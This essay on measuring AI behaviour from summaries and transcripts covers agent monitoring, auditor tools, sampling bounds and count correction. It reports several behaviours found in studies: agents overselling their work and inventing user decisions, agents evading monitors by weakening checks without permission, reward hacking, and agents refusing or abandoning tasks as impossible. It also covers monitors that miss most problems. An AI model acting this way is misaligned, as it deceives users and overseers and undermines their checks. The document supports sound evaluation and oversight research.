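Suppose 20 of 1,000 conversations involve abuse. A sensitive tool might flag 19 of them, along with 49 harmless ones. Its recall is 95% and its precision only 28%, but staff can find almost all the abuse by reading 68 conversations instead of 1,000. A more cautious tool might flag 12 abusive conversations and 2 harmless ones. Its precision would be 86%, but staff would miss 8 of the 20 abusive conversations.

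The cautious tool is better for measuring prevalence. It would put the share of abusive conversations at 1.4%, close to the true 2%, while the sensitive tool would put it at 6.8%.

Anthropic's safety team has used Clio to catch abuse. In one case, staff used Clio to find many accounts producing search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found they were working together, and banned them. For safety work, Anthropic also turns off the minimum group sizes so that small groups still appear, and authorized staff can trace a group back to individual accounts. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone automatically based on Clio's groups.

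In that setting, a false alarm wastes some staff time, while a bland description could hide real abuse. But the defence depends on someone reading the conversations afterwards, which the outside researchers couldn't do, nor can readers of the published results.

Clio also doesn't need exaggerated names to find every possible harm. It could check whether each conversation contains reckless advice and add the count to the description. "Disputes with landlords, with reckless advice in 8 of 400 conversations" would lead a safety team to the same conversations as "Reckless legal advice" and show everyone else that the problem was rare.

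## Audits and monitoring of AI agents

AI companies and government institutes test AI agents by giving them tasks and recording what they do. A single round of tests can produce more text than the evaluators could read. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 runs, in which nine models each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Many of the transcripts had over 10,000 words. If they averaged that length, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,260 hours, or two years of full-time work, to read them all. Transluce, a research lab that makes tools for analyzing transcripts, reports in *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)* that a single transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens. Evaluators therefore have models do much of the reading.

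Reporting only how many tasks each model solved would avoid the reading, but the institute's transcripts showed behavior that the scores didn't. One model, which the institute calls B4, refused to do the work in at least 30% of its attempts, so its score couldn't show whether it was able to solve the tasks it refused. It typed many of its refusals into the tool for submitting answers, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Three other models often gave up after a first try and said that the task was impossible or asked the user for help.

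The institute's staff first read some failed runs from ten of the tasks, then used code, keyword searches and a second model to count what they had noticed. The counts matter because the most memorable behaviour wasn't the most important. One model gave up on a task with a long message that began "My dearest friend". B4's refusals were dull and repetitive, but they affected how its score should be interpreted. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the refusal rates themselves are weak evidence about current agents.

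### Three uses of a transcript report

People use reports on transcripts to find an example of a behaviour, to estimate how often it occurs, or to explain why it occurs. Both kinds of summary error can harm each use:

| Use | If the report inflates the rare | If the report drops the rare |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an example | Staff waste time on false alarms | Nobody learns of the one serious case |
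| Estimating how often | The team works on the wrong problem | The agent seems safer than it is |
| Explaining why | A striking but incidental event gets the blame | The real cause is missing |

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that how much each error matters depends on the use. Someone checking whether a coding agent ever deleted a database should mainly avoid missing cases, because deletions are rare and people can check each reported one by hand. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes AI companies working this way, with models called monitors that read transcripts of the companies' own agents and flag suspicious activity for people to review.

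Detectors can still raise many false alarms when hijacked runs are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector that would rate a random hijacked run as more suspicious than a random other run about 88% of the time. When only 2% of runs were hijacked, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every real one. At that rate, finding 16 of the 20 serious incidents in 1,000 transcripts would also mean reading about 195 harmless runs.

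A model that summarizes only the flagged runs can also mislead readers about how the agent usually behaves, even if the summary is faithful. In this example, incidents make up about 8% of the flagged runs, four times their share of all 1,000 transcripts.

Monitors can also miss most problems. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared a model judge with human reviewers on conversations with agents that handle transactions, and found that the judge caught one in five problems. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three models agreed well with people about whether a coding agent had damaged its environment or used too many resources. But they struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions, because that required tracking all its actions through a long log. Reports may therefore omit problems that build up over many steps more often than those visible in a single step.

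Both kinds of error matter for estimates, because the right priority depends on how often a problem occurs as well as how bad it is. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 runs each delete a file, losing five hours of work, and 150 runs each time out, losing one hour. The timeouts lose more time in total, 150 hours against 100. If a report gives the team the impression that 10% of runs delete a file, the team will think deletions lose 500 hours and will probably fix them first.

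Explaining a behaviour requires a comparison. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 runs fail, and 60 of those contain a tool error. A summary of the failures might well blame tool errors. But if 240 of the 800 successful runs contain one too, then

risk ratio = (60 / 300) ÷ (140 / 700) = 20% ÷ 20% = 1

Runs with a tool error fail no more often than runs without one. Even if they failed much more often, that wouldn't prove that tool errors cause failures, since difficult tasks might cause both. Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing successful and failed runs in this way before trying to explain anything.

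A judge can also create a false link between tool errors and failure. If it detects 90% of the tool errors in failed runs, where there is a failure to explain, but only half of those in successful runs, it will report 54 of 60 in the failed runs and 120 of 240 in the successful ones. Runs with a reported tool error will seem to fail 31% of the time and the others 18%, a risk ratio of about 1.8.

Faulty benchmark tasks can make AI agents look much less reliable than they are. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models on τ-bench Airline, in which agents help simulated airline customers. The researchers had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read transcripts, then checked each task by hand. They found that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised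 the average share of tasks that models completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The researchers started by looking for tasks that nearly every model fails, and removing such tasks will raise the average score even if the tasks are sound. But they removed only those in which they had found a specific fault, and another group had independently found many of the same faults.

### What current tools do

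Docent, Transluce's tool for reading transcripts, separates exploring a collection from measuring how common something is. If a user asks why an agent fails, a model can read the transcripts one at a time and name the main failures in each. Docent then groups the failures into categories and splits the categories until each is specific enough to act on. Like Anthropic Insights, Docent avoids counting across one long input, but its category names could be exaggerated in the same way.

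Transluce advises users to define what they mean by "prevalent". Its sample request defines prevalent failures only as common in the dataset, which leaves the threshold to the model. Docent's reports cite the runs behind each claim, so a user can check that a failure happened. But 40 citations don't show that a failure is common unless the report also gives the total number of runs.

Transluce tells users who want to measure prevalence to refine a judge, which means turning a vague idea such as "cheating" into a detailed procedure that a model can apply to every transcript. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applied this method to about 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and the lab's own work. One judge looked for overselling, in which an agent makes its work seem more complete or better tested than it is. The other looked for monitor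 evasion, in which an agent weakens the checks on its work without permission.

| Behaviour | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce, all cases | Transluce, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

Reporting severe cases separately keeps readers from overestimating how common they are. In one milder case of overselling, an agent listed a link on a web page as verified although it couldn't see the page. In a severe case, an agent invented a record of a dozen decisions by the user. A summary that gave the 34.7% figure and described only the severe case would make severe overselling seem 19 times as common as it was.

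One user also accounted for 41 of the severe cases of monitor evasion, almost half. Without those 41, the rate would be about 1% instead of 1.9%. Transluce suggests that this user's sessions had explicit rules about code review, which gave the agents more rules to break. So the 1.9% rate fairly describes this dataset but not necessarily a typical user's sessions.

These rates may be too low. A second model reviewed every case the judge had called severe and could overrule it, but didn't look for severe cases the judge had missed. Transluce also found it harder to detect omissions, such as an agent never starting a required review, because that meant checking the whole transcript. It compared the judges with only a small set of hand-labelled transcripts, so it's hard to say how many cases they missed.

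Transect, a tool released in October 2026, helps people follow a single long agent run. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) demonstrate it on a run in which an agent and its sub-agents generated almost 13 million tokens while writing a machine-learning paper. A judge labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs with an activity, such as debugging or writing up. The report puts the labels on a timeline and links each one to its source in the transcript, so readers can check it.

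The judge labelled only two of the 580 outputs "Hypothesising", but it gave each output just one main label, so the labels wouldn't show an idea the agent proposed briefly while doing something else. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as only weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. They also point out that one run can't support general claims about an agent's research ability.

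The judge labelled each output five times and gave the same label every time for 81.7% of them. The labels are therefore fairly stable, but a judge can make the same mistake five times. Both the judge and the agent were Claude Opus 4.7, so they may have shared some blind spots. People would need to label some of the outputs independently to check whether the judge's labels are right.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to this work. Its contributors include CAISI, a US government centre that had earlier used such tools to find agents cheating on tests, as its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* explains. The guide recommends reading some transcripts first, then narrowing the question, building a scanner (an automated check for one behaviour) and comparing its results with human labels. It advises drawing conclusions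 from statistics on the whole collection and using examples only to communicate a finding.

Some of this advice makes the sample less representative on purpose. If mental health crises make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations, for instance, the guide suggests reading a larger share of them. Suppose an evaluator reads 50 crisis conversations and 50 others, and finds bad advice in ten of the first group and one of the second. That is 11% of the sample, but the estimate for all conversations is

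0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%

A model that summarizes the sample can't make this correction unless it knows how the evaluator chose the conversations.

Dubois and colleagues also recommend checking transcripts that a scanner didn't flag, since any missed cases will be there. In their example, they first searched for refusals using words such as "sorry", and missed many that were worded differently. They then used a model as the scanner, but had to widen its definition of refusal after finding agents that abandoned a task by claiming it was impossible. A count based on the keyword search or the original definition would have been too low.

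Evaluators can also test whether a few unusual transcripts are driving an average. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 transcripts and took a sample of 27,803, with at most 30 for each combination of model, task and supporting software. A model labelled the actions in every step, and code turned the labels into measures such as how often an agent made plans. The researchers then split each model's transcripts for a task randomly into two halves and compared the averages. If r is the correlation between the halves across all models and tasks, the reliability of a measure is

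ρ = 2r / (1 + r)

Zhao and colleagues kept only measures with a reliability of at least 0.7, which requires a correlation of about 0.54 between two halves of each model's runs. If one strange run out of 30 accounts for most of a model's average, that average will be high in one half and low in the other, so a measure with many such averages will fail. The test can't detect a judge that exaggerates consistently, because both halves will be wrong in the same way.

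All these methods depend on having the right categories. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, had models create categories from the transcripts using grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers label events, group the labels, and continue until new data produce no new groups. The models' categories covered 74% to 91% of the types of failure that human experts had identified in three sets of transcripts. But in one set, they matched the experts' explanations for only 58% of individual runs.

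Lu and colleagues warn that people should treat such categories as hypotheses to review, because the categories can reflect the biases of the model that made them. Stopping when the last few batches produce almost no new categories probably captures the common failures, but may miss a rare one that has not come up yet. The models also merged new categories into existing ones where they could, which might hide a rare failure inside a common one.

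### An auditor whose results depend on its context

Some tools create the tests and also read the transcripts. In Petri, an auditor model invents a situation and plays both the user and the computer system. A target model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for a behaviour such as flattery.

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested whether the material an auditor receives changes the scores. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 each audited two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The auditor received either nothing extra, a real codebase, or access to transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark. With transcript access, it could see how many transcripts showed the behaviour and could sample transcripts with or without it. The researchers ran 20 audits of each kind and averaged three judges' scores.

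The scores changed most for reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task:

| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5, Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

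With the same auditor and judges, Grok 4.5 could therefore seem almost free of reward hacking (1.3) or extremely prone to it (9.1). Neither the codebase nor the transcripts consistently affected the results for sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests.

A follow-up experiment suggests that striking transcripts had not influenced the auditor. When the auditor received only the abstract of the paper describing the benchmark, the scores rose almost as much. The auditor probably learned from the abstract what kind of test would provoke the behaviour. The transcripts also had no clear effect in another experiment, which used different wording to describe reward hacking.

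The study is good evidence that an audit's score depends on the auditor's instructions and materials, but it can't show which scores are too high or too low, because nobody knows how often these models reward hack in ordinary use. The auditor that provokes the most reward hacking is the most useful for finding an example, but none of these scores is a suitable estimate of how often it happens, because the auditor was trying to provoke it. Two models' scores can be safely compared only if their auditors used the same underlying model, instructions and materials.

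### What a clean sample can rule out

Evaluators often want to show that a behaviour is rare or absent. If it occurs in a share p of all runs, the chance that a random sample of n runs doesn't include it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, at least 95% of samples that size would include the behaviour.

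| Random transcripts, all clean | The rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Finding no serious incidents in 300 transcripts is compatible with a rate of one in every 100 runs. For an agent that does 10,000 tasks a day, that would be 100 incidents a day. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that its staff didn't choose the transcripts they read in a way that would support an upper bound on the incident rate, and suggests choosing them that way in future.

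The rule assumes that whoever reads the sample notices every case. If a judge catches only a share r of them, the bound becomes

3 / (r × n)

If a judge catches only one case in five, it could flag none of 300 transcripts even when the behavior being audited occurs in 5% of the agent's transcripts. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so evaluators can't safely reuse a catch rate measured on another agent. The paper recommends checking a random sample in which the evaluator knows each transcript's chance of selection.

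Repeated attempts at the same task also provide less information than they seem to. Each model in the institute's study made 710 attempts, ten at each of 71 tasks. If a model had never shown some behaviour in those attempts, the rule would give an upper bound of about 0.4% on the behaviour's rate for those 71 tasks. But if the behaviour depends entirely on the task, ten attempts at one task provide no more information than one. The bound for new tasks of the same kind would then be 3/71, or about 4%.

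A bound also applies only to the population the sample came from. Transluce reported severe monitor evasion in 0.0% of 3,671 of its own sessions. That figure is rounded, so it could mean zero cases or one, with an upper bound of about 0.08% or 0.13% respectively. At the SWE-chat rate of 1.9%, there would have been about 70 cases. Transluce's sessions were strong evidence of how its own agents behaved there, but someone who had seen only those sessions would have badly underestimated how often severe evasion occurred in other people's.

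A chosen example doesn't put a bound on how common a behaviour is. If a report describes one run in which an agent deleted a database, the reader learns only that it happened at least once. The rate could be one run in 1,000 or one in two. An example of good behaviour doesn't show that bad behaviour is rare, either. Adding more examples doesn't help the reader estimate the rate if the model chose them because they were striking.

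Evaluators can combine a targeted search with a random sample. Suppose a monitor flags 68 of 1,000 transcripts, and staff read all 68 and find 19 serious incidents. They then read a random 300 of the other 932 and find none. The upper bound on the incident rate among those 932 is about 1%, or nine incidents, so they can report at least 19 incidents and probably no more than 28. If they had read only the flagged transcripts, they would have no upper limit.

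## Trials of remedies

### Counting before writing

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. A general request for accuracy did not stop models from making sweeping claims about scientific papers, so a more specific request may be needed. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) asked models to work out how many reviews were positive and how many were negative, then write a summary that reflected those numbers. They borrowed the idea from psychology research showing that people make fewer mistakes about probability when asked "how many out of 100" instead of "how likely".

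The study tested five models, none newer than 2024, on 900 sets of eight product reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were split evenly between two sides, and the rest were split 75/25 one way or the other. The table shows how far the summaries' mix of positive and negative sentences was from the reviews' mix, where 0 is a perfect match. Both prompts told the model to think step by step, and the second also told it to count.

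| Model | Mostly positive reviews: without counting | With counting | Mostly negative reviews: without counting | With counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.46 |

The gains were small, and the summaries of mostly negative reviews remained far from the true mix of praise and criticism. The summaries may have favoured praise regardless of the reviews' content, but the software that classified the sentences may also have been biased towards rating them as positive.

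Results differed on a second measure, of how unevenly a summary treats the two sides. On the skewed sets of reviews, the counting instruction alone worsened scores by 1% to 3% for the four larger models. Combined with the instruction to think step by step, it improved scores by roughly 5% to 9% in most cases. Llama 3.1 8B did worse either way.

The small model may have done worse because it didn't count. In an example from the paper, Llama 3.1 70B opened its summary with "Out of 8 reviews, 4 are positive and 4 are negative", while the 8B model skipped the count and wrote only that the product had mixed reviews. Huang and colleagues attribute this to small models being worse at following instructions with several parts. They didn't compare their prompt with one that asked for percentages, so the benefit may come from counting itself rather than from the "how many out of" wording.

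The most useful result comes from a prompt that gave the models the true counts, which produced the fairest summaries on both measures. Models can therefore write a more proportional summary when they have the right numbers, but a user with thousands of reviews usually doesn't have them. If the model has to count such a collection in one reading, it will often get the numbers wrong, and its summary will repeat the error.

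### Choosing among several summaries

DeYoung and colleagues tried choosing among finished summaries instead of changing the prompt. A small model labels each film review as positive or negative, and the share of positive reviews becomes the target. The summarizing model writes five different summaries, another small model scores the sentiment of each, and software keeps the one closest to the target. For the comedy *You Don't Mess with the Zohan*, the target was 37% and the five summaries scored 24%, 29%, 41%, 43% and 43%, so the method would keep the one that scored 41%.

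Using a small model to select summaries raised the correlation between the summaries' sentiment and the films' real scores from 0.78 to 0.88 for PRIMERA, an older model, but only from 0.90 to 0.92 for GPT-4. Part of the gain comes from using the same small model to grade the summaries. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of PRIMERA's summaries, two of the researchers preferred the selected ones significantly more often, but the pairs came from the fifth of films where the two summaries differed most in sentiment.

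When the target was the film's real score rather than an estimate, GPT-4's correlation reached 0.96. So GPT-4 had often written a better summary than the one the method picked, and much of the remaining error came from estimating the target.

For medical reviews, the method kept a summary only if its conclusion matched that of most of the individual trials. If none of the five summaries did, it returned nothing. With GPT-4, it returned no summary for 45% of the reviews, and 64.0% of the summaries it did return matched the pooled result, the same percentage as before. Abstaining therefore brought little measurable benefit here, though it may still be sensible in medicine, where a misleading summary can do real harm. Part of the problem was that the method compared summaries with the majority of trials, which can disagree with the pooled result.

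Selection also does little to keep rare events in a summary, because leaving them out barely changes an average. Even a selector designed to favor rare events would need at least one candidate summary that mentions them. If each of five candidates has an independent 10% chance of mentioning a rare event, at least one will mention it only 41% of the time. Five summaries by the same model will probably share many omissions, which would make the real figure lower.

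### Deciding the content before writing

Another approach is to decide what the summary should convey before a model writes it. Aghaebe and colleagues had a large Qwen model read each film review and record whether the review was positive or negative about each of seven aspects, such as the script, the performances and the pacing. Software merged these records into one set of judgements. A second model turned each merged judgement into a sentence and combined the sentences into a summary, without reading the reviews.

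The merging step chooses the set of judgements ω that disagrees least with the reviews overall. If the disagreements simply add up, it minimizes

D(ω) = Σ d(ω, Kᵢ)

Here Kᵢ is the record for review i, and d is the number of aspects on which it differs from ω. Suppose 14 critics praise a film's script and 6 criticize it. Calling the script good disagrees with 6 reviews and calling it bad disagrees with 14, so the software calls it good. Aghaebe and colleagues present their method as an alternative to majority voting, but when d is simply summed over the reviews and the aspects are unrelated, the method gives the majority's verdict on every aspect. The summary can then reflect the 6 negative reviews only if the software also outputs the counts.

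GPT-4.1 rated the models' outputs for prevalence out of 10. Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.3 when prompted to fuse all the reviews and 6.6 with merging, while Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 3.5 to 7.0. Merging hardly changed the scores of two Qwen models. GPT-5 scored 6.8 when it fused the reviews and 6.3 when it fused the merged judgements.

The method therefore seems to help weak models and not strong ones. The weak models' gain may come as much from having a 72-billion-parameter model extract the judgements as from the merging. The study didn't test small models that extracted the judgements themselves. The seven aspects are also fixed, so a complaint that fits none of them, such as one about an offensive stereotype, can be lost before the summary is written.

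### Matching the sample to the collection

WARP, the proportional selection method from Thakur and colleagues, controls which texts the model reads. It is designed to pick a few texts whose mix of opinions is as close as possible to that of the whole collection.

A model first labels every text with its topic and the strength of its opinion, on a seven-level scale from −30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive). The share of texts at each level becomes the target. When a user asks about a topic such as a hotel's pool, the system retrieves 200 candidate texts and can search again if some opinions are too scarce. In the simplest version, it then adds on-topic texts one at a time, each time choosing the one that brings the mix of opinions closest to the target.

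WARP measures closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which counts how far opinions would have to move as well as how many. Suppose 60% of reviewers rate the pool +20 and 40% rate it −20, but the selected texts are split 80/20. A fifth of the selection has to move 40 points, so the distance is 0.2 × 40 = 8. The table shows the average distances for selections of 20 texts, using the version of WARP that suited each collection:

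| Collection | Ordinary retrieval | WARP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 13.6 | 2.8 | 80% |
| Car reviews | 13.3 | 4.1 | 69% |
| Forum posts by Amazon sellers | 10.3 | 5.9 | 43% |

More than half of the improvement on hotels came from removing off-topic reviews, a simpler step than matching. Only 40% of the hotel reviews from ordinary retrieval were about the topic in the question, and removing the others cut the distance from 13.6 to 7.4. A version that matched the mix but ignored the order of the seven levels reached 3.0, so the more elaborate distance, which accounts for order, made little difference.

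Both the target and the score came from a model's labels, so a consistent labelling bias could have inflated these results. Thakur and colleagues checked this using a target based on hotel guests' star ratings, and WARP still cut the distance by at least 47%.

The benefit shrank once a model wrote an answer from the selected texts. With five texts per answer, a panel of five models preferred the WARP answer for 51 of 156 questions and the ordinary one for 8, with 97 ties. The paper reports an 86% win rate, which counts only the 59 questions that weren't ties. A method that selects texts only for variety did about as well, with 54 wins and 7 losses.

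WARP can also drop rare opinions by design. In a selection of 20, one text makes up 5%. If 2% of reviewers hold some opinion, including one of their reviews overstates it by 3 percentage points and including none understates it by 2, so leaving it out gives the closer match. The cutoff for leaving an opinion out is about 2.5% for 20 texts and 10% for five. WARP tracks only how positive or negative each text is, so a selection with the right share of complaints can still misrepresent what reviewers complain about.

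### Labelling every item

In label-then-count, a model labels each item and ordinary code tallies the labels. This avoids sampling, and the model no longer has to do the tallying, which was the hardest step for models on Oolong.

*LCM* (2026) gives the model a tool for processing every item in a file. The model names the file and supplies a prompt and an output format, and software applies the prompt to each item, several at a time. Because the software controls the loop, the model can't stop halfway or skip dull items.

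In other systems, the model writes the loop itself. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores the input as a variable in a programming environment. The main model initially gets only basic information about the input, such as its length and a short extract from the beginning. It then writes code that inspects the text, splits it up and calls a model on the pieces. The results stay in variables, and only a shortened printout returns to the main model, so its context window doesn't fill up.

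In Lumer and Paul (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, the main model's code starts full agents instead, each able to search files and run code of its own. These are the scores for GPT-5 on Oolong's synthetic half, where the first column covers 50 questions from one dataset and the second covers 199 questions from the full range of lengths:

| Method | 131,000 tokens | 1,000 to 4 million tokens |
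|---|---|---|
| Reads the full text | 44.0 | 59.2 |
| Writes code but can't call a model on the pieces | 36.0 | – |
| Writes code and calls a model on the pieces | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Coding agent | – | 71.8 |
| Starts agents that read the items | – | 81.4 |

The second row is the most informative. Code can count only the items it can identify, and a model that can't call another model on pieces of the text has to identify them by keyword. Keyword counting did worse than reading the text. Judging the items requires a language model, but code is better at tallying them.

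The gap between 44 and 56 could be partly chance, since each score has a margin of about 14 points. The second column has more questions, but its first row isn't quite a fair baseline because about three in ten of those questions had inputs longer than GPT-5 can read at once. The coding agent is a better comparison, and the system that starts agents beat it by 9.6 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same system scored 89.8.

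Even so, Lumer and Paul's system scored only 69.3 with GPT-5 on questions with numerical answers, compared with over 86 on questions about which label or user is most common. Oolong's harsh scoring of near misses explains some of this gap. The system also got worse as inputs grew. It scored at least 86% at every length up to 64,000 tokens, but between 53% and 80% at lengths of 500,000 tokens or more. There were about 15 questions at each length.

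Letting a model organize the work can also be expensive. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Claude Opus 4.6 had tools to read part of a document and to start copies of itself. It started so many copies that it used up $300 on a 100-question test, and its counts were still too high. Zhang and colleagues found that their system's median run cost less than having GPT-5 read the text, but a few long runs raised its average to $0.43 per question, compared with $0.14 for GPT-5. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated their experiments with two open-weight models, reports redundant calls, badly formatted answers and sharp increases in token use.

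Training may help. *Trained Agentic Context Management* describes a small model trained to divide a document among copies of itself, each limited to 8,000 tokens. On inputs of 320,000 tokens it scored 0.470, about the same as GPT-5.4, which scored 0.479 when given the whole text, although neither score is good. Part of the training dealt with items that cross a boundary between sections. Each copy counts the items that start in its section and reads on until the last one ends, to avoid counting an item twice or missing it.

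That problem doesn't arise with 1,000 separate transcripts or reviews. A plain loop over them is enough, and it is cheaper and easier to check than a system that generates its own plan for dividing the work. Recursion is more useful for continuous text such as a novel or a long recording.

### Correcting the count

Counting labels exactly doesn't remove the errors in them, and false alarms can inflate the counts of rare behaviours. Correcting for these errors requires the labelling model's sensitivity (also called recall) and its specificity, the share of clean items it leaves unflagged.

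Suppose 1% of 10,000 transcripts show some behaviour, and the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. It flags 90 of the 100 real cases and, by mistake, 297 of the 9,900 clean transcripts. Only 23% of these 387 flags are correct. A report that gave the raw count would put the behaviour's frequency at 3.87%, almost four times the true rate, even though the model classifies nearly 97% of the transcripts correctly.

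Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and correct for it with

prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0087 / 0.87, which gives the true 1%.

The formula works perfectly here because the example supplies the exact error rates. In practice, evaluators have to estimate them, and a small mistake about specificity can swamp the answer:

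| Specificity the evaluator assumes | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 96% | −0.15% |
| 96.5% | 0.43% |
| 97% (correct) | 1.00% |
| 97.5% | 1.57% |
| 98% | 2.13% |

An error of one percentage point in specificity either doubles the estimate or gives an impossible negative value. Specificity matters this much because it applies to the 99% of transcripts that are clean. Sensitivity matters much less, and assuming 80% instead of 90% changes the estimate only from 1.00% to 1.13%. The problem mostly disappears for a common behaviour. If the true prevalence were 30%, assuming a specificity of 98% would give 30.8%.

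Measuring specificity precisely enough requires labelling many clean transcripts by hand. With 500, the margin of error is about ±1.5 points, which is larger than the full range of values in the table. Reducing it to ±0.2 points would take about 28,000 transcripts.

### Adding a random sample of human labels

A safer approach is to have people label a random sample of the same collection. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines those labels with the model's labels for everything. In its simplest form,

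estimate = h + (F − f)

Here h is the share of the sample in which people find the behaviour, f is the share of the sample that the model flags, and F is the share of the whole collection that the model flags. The term in brackets adjusts for a sample that happens to contain unusually many or few flagged items.

Suppose the collection has 100,000 transcripts and the model flags 3.87% of them. People label a random 2,000 and find the behaviour in 20, while the model flags 77 of the same 2,000. The estimate is 1.00% + (3.87% − 3.85%) = 1.02%. The evaluator doesn't need to know the model's sensitivity or specificity, and even a poor model doesn't bias the estimate.

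A poor model can make the estimate less precise, however. These are the approximate margins of error in this example, all with 2,000 human labels:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.44 points |
| Simple formula, model with 97% specificity | ±0.77 points |
| Same model, with its adjustment scaled down | ±0.39 points |
| Simple formula, model with 99.9% specificity | ±0.20 points |

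With 97% specificity, the sample contains about 59 false alarms and 20 real cases, so random variation in the false alarms adds more noise than the model's labels remove. Multiplying the adjustment by a weight below 1, about 0.23 here, prevents this, but the model's labels then help very little. At 99.9% specificity, they help as much as several thousand extra human labels would.

Choosing which transcripts people read also helps. If they label a random 500 of the flagged transcripts and a random 1,500 of the unflagged ones, and the evaluator weights each group by its true size, the margin falls to about ±0.21 points even with the 97% model. The margin falls because the flagged group contains 90% of the real cases but makes up less than 4% of the collection. The unflagged sample is still essential because it is the only check on what the model misses.

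All of these methods treat the human labels as correct, which is doubtful for behaviours that people disagree about, such as flattery.

Once the evaluator has a corrected figure, a model can still write the summary. The prompt should include that figure so the model does not have to estimate it. In the REFER test, for example, models received the true counts.

### Finding the categories first

Counting misses any category that nobody thought to define. If evaluators have a model check 1,000 transcripts for deleted files and invented test results, the tally won't show that the agent also emailed customers without permission, however carefully they correct the numbers.

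People can find rare behaviours through open-ended exploration, either by reading transcripts or by grouping them with a tool such as Clio or Docent. A preference for striking material is useful at this stage, as it is when staff search for abuse. Asking several models helps less than it might seem, since they tend to pick the same highlights. The sample also has to be large enough. By the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule, it takes about 3,000 random transcripts to have a 95% chance of including a behaviour that occurs in one run in 1,000.

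The evaluators then define each behaviour, test the labelling model against human labels, and count how often the behaviour occurs in transcripts they did not use in the exploration. Reusing the explored transcripts would inflate the counts, because people are more likely to notice a behaviour in a sample where it happens to be unusually common.

For example, suppose an agent has 50 unrelated bad habits, each of which appears in 2% of its runs. In a sample of 100 transcripts, each habit should appear about twice, but there is a 54% chance that at least one appears six times or more. The evaluators would notice that habit first, and if they counted it in the same 100 transcripts, they would report a rate of at least 6%, which is at least three times the true rate. Its expected rate in a fresh sample would still be 2%.

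The definition also has to stay fixed during the count. If evaluators widen it whenever they find an interesting near miss, the measured rate will rise for reasons unrelated to the agent. Giving the labelling model a "something else notable" option lets it record new behaviours without changing the existing categories. If people find a new behaviour among the cases with that label, they can define it and measure it on another fresh batch.
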